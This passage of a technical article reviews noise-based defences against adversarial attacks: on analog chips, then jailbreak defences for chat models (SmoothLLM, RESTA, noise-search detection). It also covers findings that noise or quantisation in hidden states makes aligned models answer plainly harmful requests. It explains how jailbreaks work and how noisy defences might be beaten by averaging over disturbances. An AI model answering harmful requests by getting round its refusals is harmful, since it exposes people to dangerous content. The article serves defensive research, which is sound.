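Conductances also drift over time. In simulations, clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week, while robustness tended to increase. But the attack success rate excludes images that the network already gets wrong, so a network can look more robust while classifying fewer images correctly overall. Drift also makes training harder. Klein found that training with noise was the best way to prepare a network for noisy hardware, but only if the noise in training matched the noise in use, and temperature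 changes make that difficult.

### Did the attackers average over the noise?

For the main results on the real chip, Lammie and colleagues computed the perturbations on the simulated chip. They then ran a stronger test, in which the attacker has full access to the hardware:

1. Send 2,000 random vectors through each crossbar and record the outputs.
2. Find the weights that best reproduce those outputs, and build a software copy of the network with them.
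3. Run the current image on the chip and record the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
4. Compute the gradient on the software copy, using the recorded values.
5. Change the image, and repeat from step 3.

On 1,000 test images, these attacks fooled the chip more often than attacks prepared on the simulation. They still succeeded less often than attacks on the digital hardware.

Fitting the weights to 2,000 multiplications averages out much of the noise in the weight estimates. But the recorded values at each attack step come from a single noisy pass, and Lammie and colleagues do not describe any averaging of gradients over repeated passes. The same shortcut made Adv-BNN look more robust than it was, so their results probably overstate the chip's robustness too. Square Attack and OnePixel need no gradients, but they compare the model's outputs, and noise disrupts those comparisons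 too, so their lower success rates do not establish that the chip is robust.

A better test would be fairly easy to run on the simulated chip. An attacker could average the gradient over many draws of the changing noise and over many virtual chips with different programming errors. Lammie and colleagues argue that perturbations made for one chip are not useful for attacking many others, but averaging over virtual chips might produce perturbations that work on most chips.

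Lammie and colleagues expect future chips to be less robust to adversarial examples because engineers are working to reduce the noise. They suggest that designers could keep some of it on purpose.

They also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, far too large for the chip. Its task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack replaced words while trying to preserve the meaning, but did not always succeed. For example, it turned a question about visiting historic sights, museums and galleries into "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" The simulated noise again made attacks less successful, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 82.0%.

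### Why a safe radius says little about words

An image attack can change each colour value by a tiny amount, but text has no equally small change. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each one. An attacker who can only type has to replace, add or remove whole tokens, and each replacement makes the embedding jump to another point.

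The best-known attacks on chat models are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They usually have no perturbation budget, so the prompt does not need to resemble any particular original. The attacker can add a long string of odd characters or wrap the request in an invented story.

The smoothing theorem still holds if one adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, but its radius is a distance between vectors. Suppose that replacing a certain word moves its embedding by 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. Even if 100,000 noisy passes all agreed, the certified radius would be only about 0.15, so the guarantee would not cover that single replacement. It would mainly cover vectors that no typed prompt can produce. The theorem does not directly apply if the attacker adds words, because the two prompts then have different lengths.

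A guarantee for text therefore has to count tokens instead of measuring distances. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) rejects Gaussian noise for this reason and instead blocks the model's attention to randomly chosen tokens in the prompt. It doesn't delete the tokens, because deletion would change the positions of the rest.

### Voting over noisy embeddings

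The first attempts to disrupt jailbreaks with noise changed the text itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. It works because attacks that append an optimised string of characters are fragile. Some ways of changing 10% of the characters in that string cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

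Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, moved the noise to the embeddings. Their defence, RESTA, is the closest equivalent of RSE for language models, although it does not retrain the model:

1. Make ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and add different noise to the user's part of each.
2. Let the model choose the next token for each copy.
3. Add the most common choice to the response, and to all ten copies.
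4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the first 20 tokens.
5. Write the rest of the response in the ordinary way, from the prompt without noise.

Voting on the first twenty tokens is often enough because a response that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, likewise found that random vectors appended to a prompt mainly affect the first few tokens of the response. Stopping early also saves computation, since a 2,000-token response then takes 2,180 token predictions, compared with 2,000 without voting and 20,000 with voting throughout.

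Hase and colleagues tested several kinds of noise. One changes the length of each embedding but not its direction, which may carry much of the meaning. With this noise at a standard deviation of 1.0, the success rate of optimised character strings against Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, fell from 94% to 2%. For prompts that a second language model had rephrased until they worked, the rate fell from 84% to 30%.

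The noise also made the model less useful. On a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count, Vicuna followed 27.5%, down from 47% without noise. With weaker noise of 0.4, it followed 44.4%, but half of the rephrased jailbreaks succeeded. Noise may be unnecessary against the optimised strings, because a simple filter for improbable text caught all of them and rejected less than 1% of harmless prompts.

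All the attack prompts came from a public collection and had been prepared without RESTA in place. The results therefore show that existing jailbreaks often fail under noise, but not how well RESTA resists an attacker who searches for prompts that work despite the noise.

### Detecting jailbreaks by disturbing them

In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues, in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, used noise to detect jailbreaks. They observe that attackers usually begin with a request the model refuses and revise it many times before it works. Successful prompts should therefore be rare and surrounded by similar prompts that the model refuses, so a small disturbance should often bring the refusal back. It should not make the model refuse harmless prompts, because they have no refused prompts nearby.

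They tested this by adding noise in different places and at many strengths:

- **Layer:** Noise on the embeddings worked best. The deeper the layer, the less often noise produced a refusal, possibly because early noise grows as it passes through the network.
- **Token:** Disturbing the last token of the prompt was more effective than disturbing random tokens or words that looked harmful.
- **Dimension:** Changing one randomly chosen number in the embedding worked as well as changing 5, 10 or 20.
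- **Strength:** On a scale from −30 to 30, values beyond about 20 in either direction often produced gibberish. Below that, strengths that caused a refusal alternated with strengths that had no effect.

Because of this alternation, no single strength works for every prompt, so the detector has to search. It first moves an embedding step by step towards a few "anchor" tokens that often triggered refusals in earlier tests, and then tries random strengths. If any attempt produces a refusal, the detector blocks the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt without noise.

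RSE averages its passes, whereas this detector searches for a refusal, and a single one decides the outcome. The method is closer to an adversarial attack that the defender carries out on the prompt.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Vicuna-13B and how many of the checkable instructions the model followed. The character-string attack is GCG, the rephrasing attack is PAIR, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several strategies that it learns over time.

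| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 69% | 75% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 55% | 52% | 24.0% |
| RESTA | 2% | 30% | 44% | 27.5% |
| Noise search | 1% | 0% | 26% | 47.0% |

The detector does best in every column, and it hardly affects normal use because harmless prompts get an ordinary answer. But it missed 35% of the successful AutoDAN-Turbo prompts for Vicuna and 48% of those for Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, so these prompts are evidently less fragile than the premise suggests.

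The false-alarm rate was between 0% and 2% on two collections of everyday instructions. A rate this low is hard to achieve when a single refusal is enough to block a prompt. If harmless prompts each had a 0.1% chance of refusal per attempt, the detector would block about 5% of them over 50 attempts. But everyday instructions are an easy test, because harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those about poisons or computer viruses, are much closer to a refusal and would probably cause more false alarms.

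The detector is also slower for honest users than for attackers. The search stops as soon as it finds a refusal, which took 3 to 18 attempts on average for jailbreaks, depending on the model. A harmless prompt normally goes through the whole search. With a limit of 50 attempts, at which the detection rate reached about 90%, that means 50 extra runs, the same as the number of passes RSE uses.

For the adaptive test, Lin and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo directly against the defended models. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna, from 10% to 17% on Llama 2 and from 29% to 30% on Qwen2.5. PAIR's success rate never exceeded 4%. Both attacks revise a prompt after each failure, but neither optimises it specifically to withstand noise. An attacker with the model's weights could do this by averaging over many disturbances, as EOT does for images.

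The premise that adversarial inputs are fragile may depend on how the attacks work. C&W perturbations to images are fragile mainly because the attack usually stops early. Jailbreak searches also tend to stop at the first success, so the fragility of the jailbreaks they find may result more from the search than from anything common to jailbreaks in general.

### Noise can also weaken refusals

Adding noise to a model's hidden states can make it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found this while studying methods that speed up language models by calculating hidden values less precisely (*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, 2025). These methods introduce errors that resemble random noise, so the researchers also added Gaussian noise directly to the hidden states of ten chat models and gave the models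 520 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak.

The table shows four of the models at the noise level that produced the most harmful answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Noise | Harmful answers, without and with noise | Perplexity, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.045 | 1.3%, 56.7% | 7.84, 7.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.2%, 69.2% | 8.05, 14.79 |
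| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 34.6%, 73.2% | 6.13, 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.200 | 0.0%, 37.5% | 5.74, 5.81 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose their safety before their usefulness. Their example, Llama-3.1-8B, is a poor one because its perplexity nearly doubled. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B support the conclusion much better. With stronger noise, harmful answers became rare again, but only because the models produced nonsense.

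Noise in the first few layers caused most of the damage. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the hidden states of harmful requests normally form a cluster separate from those of harmless requests. Noise scattered this cluster until it overlapped with the harmless requests, which probably makes it harder for later layers to detect harmful requests.

This does not contradict the results on jailbreak detection. Noise can push a prompt across the boundary between refusing and answering in either direction, and a plainly harmful request starts on the refusing side while a successful jailbreak starts on the answering side. The detector of Lin and colleagues avoids the risk of pushing harmful requests to the answering side because it uses noise only to block prompts. RESTA, however, uses noisy copies to write the start of its answers. Its tests used only jailbreak prompts, so they do not show whether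 the noise makes the model more willing to answer plainly harmful requests.

The same risk could affect chat models on analog chips, where noise would reach the hidden states of every layer. Zhang and colleagues did not test such chips, but they found that ordinary approximation methods caused the problem. For example, storing the hidden values of Llama-3.1-8B with 8 bits instead of 16 raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to between 33% and 42%, depending on the method.

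Like RSE, their remedy, QuadA, trains the network with noise. It adds noise to the hidden states during safety training, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests with the noise present. They report that models trained this way stay safe under different approximation methods and resist several adaptive jailbreak attacks.
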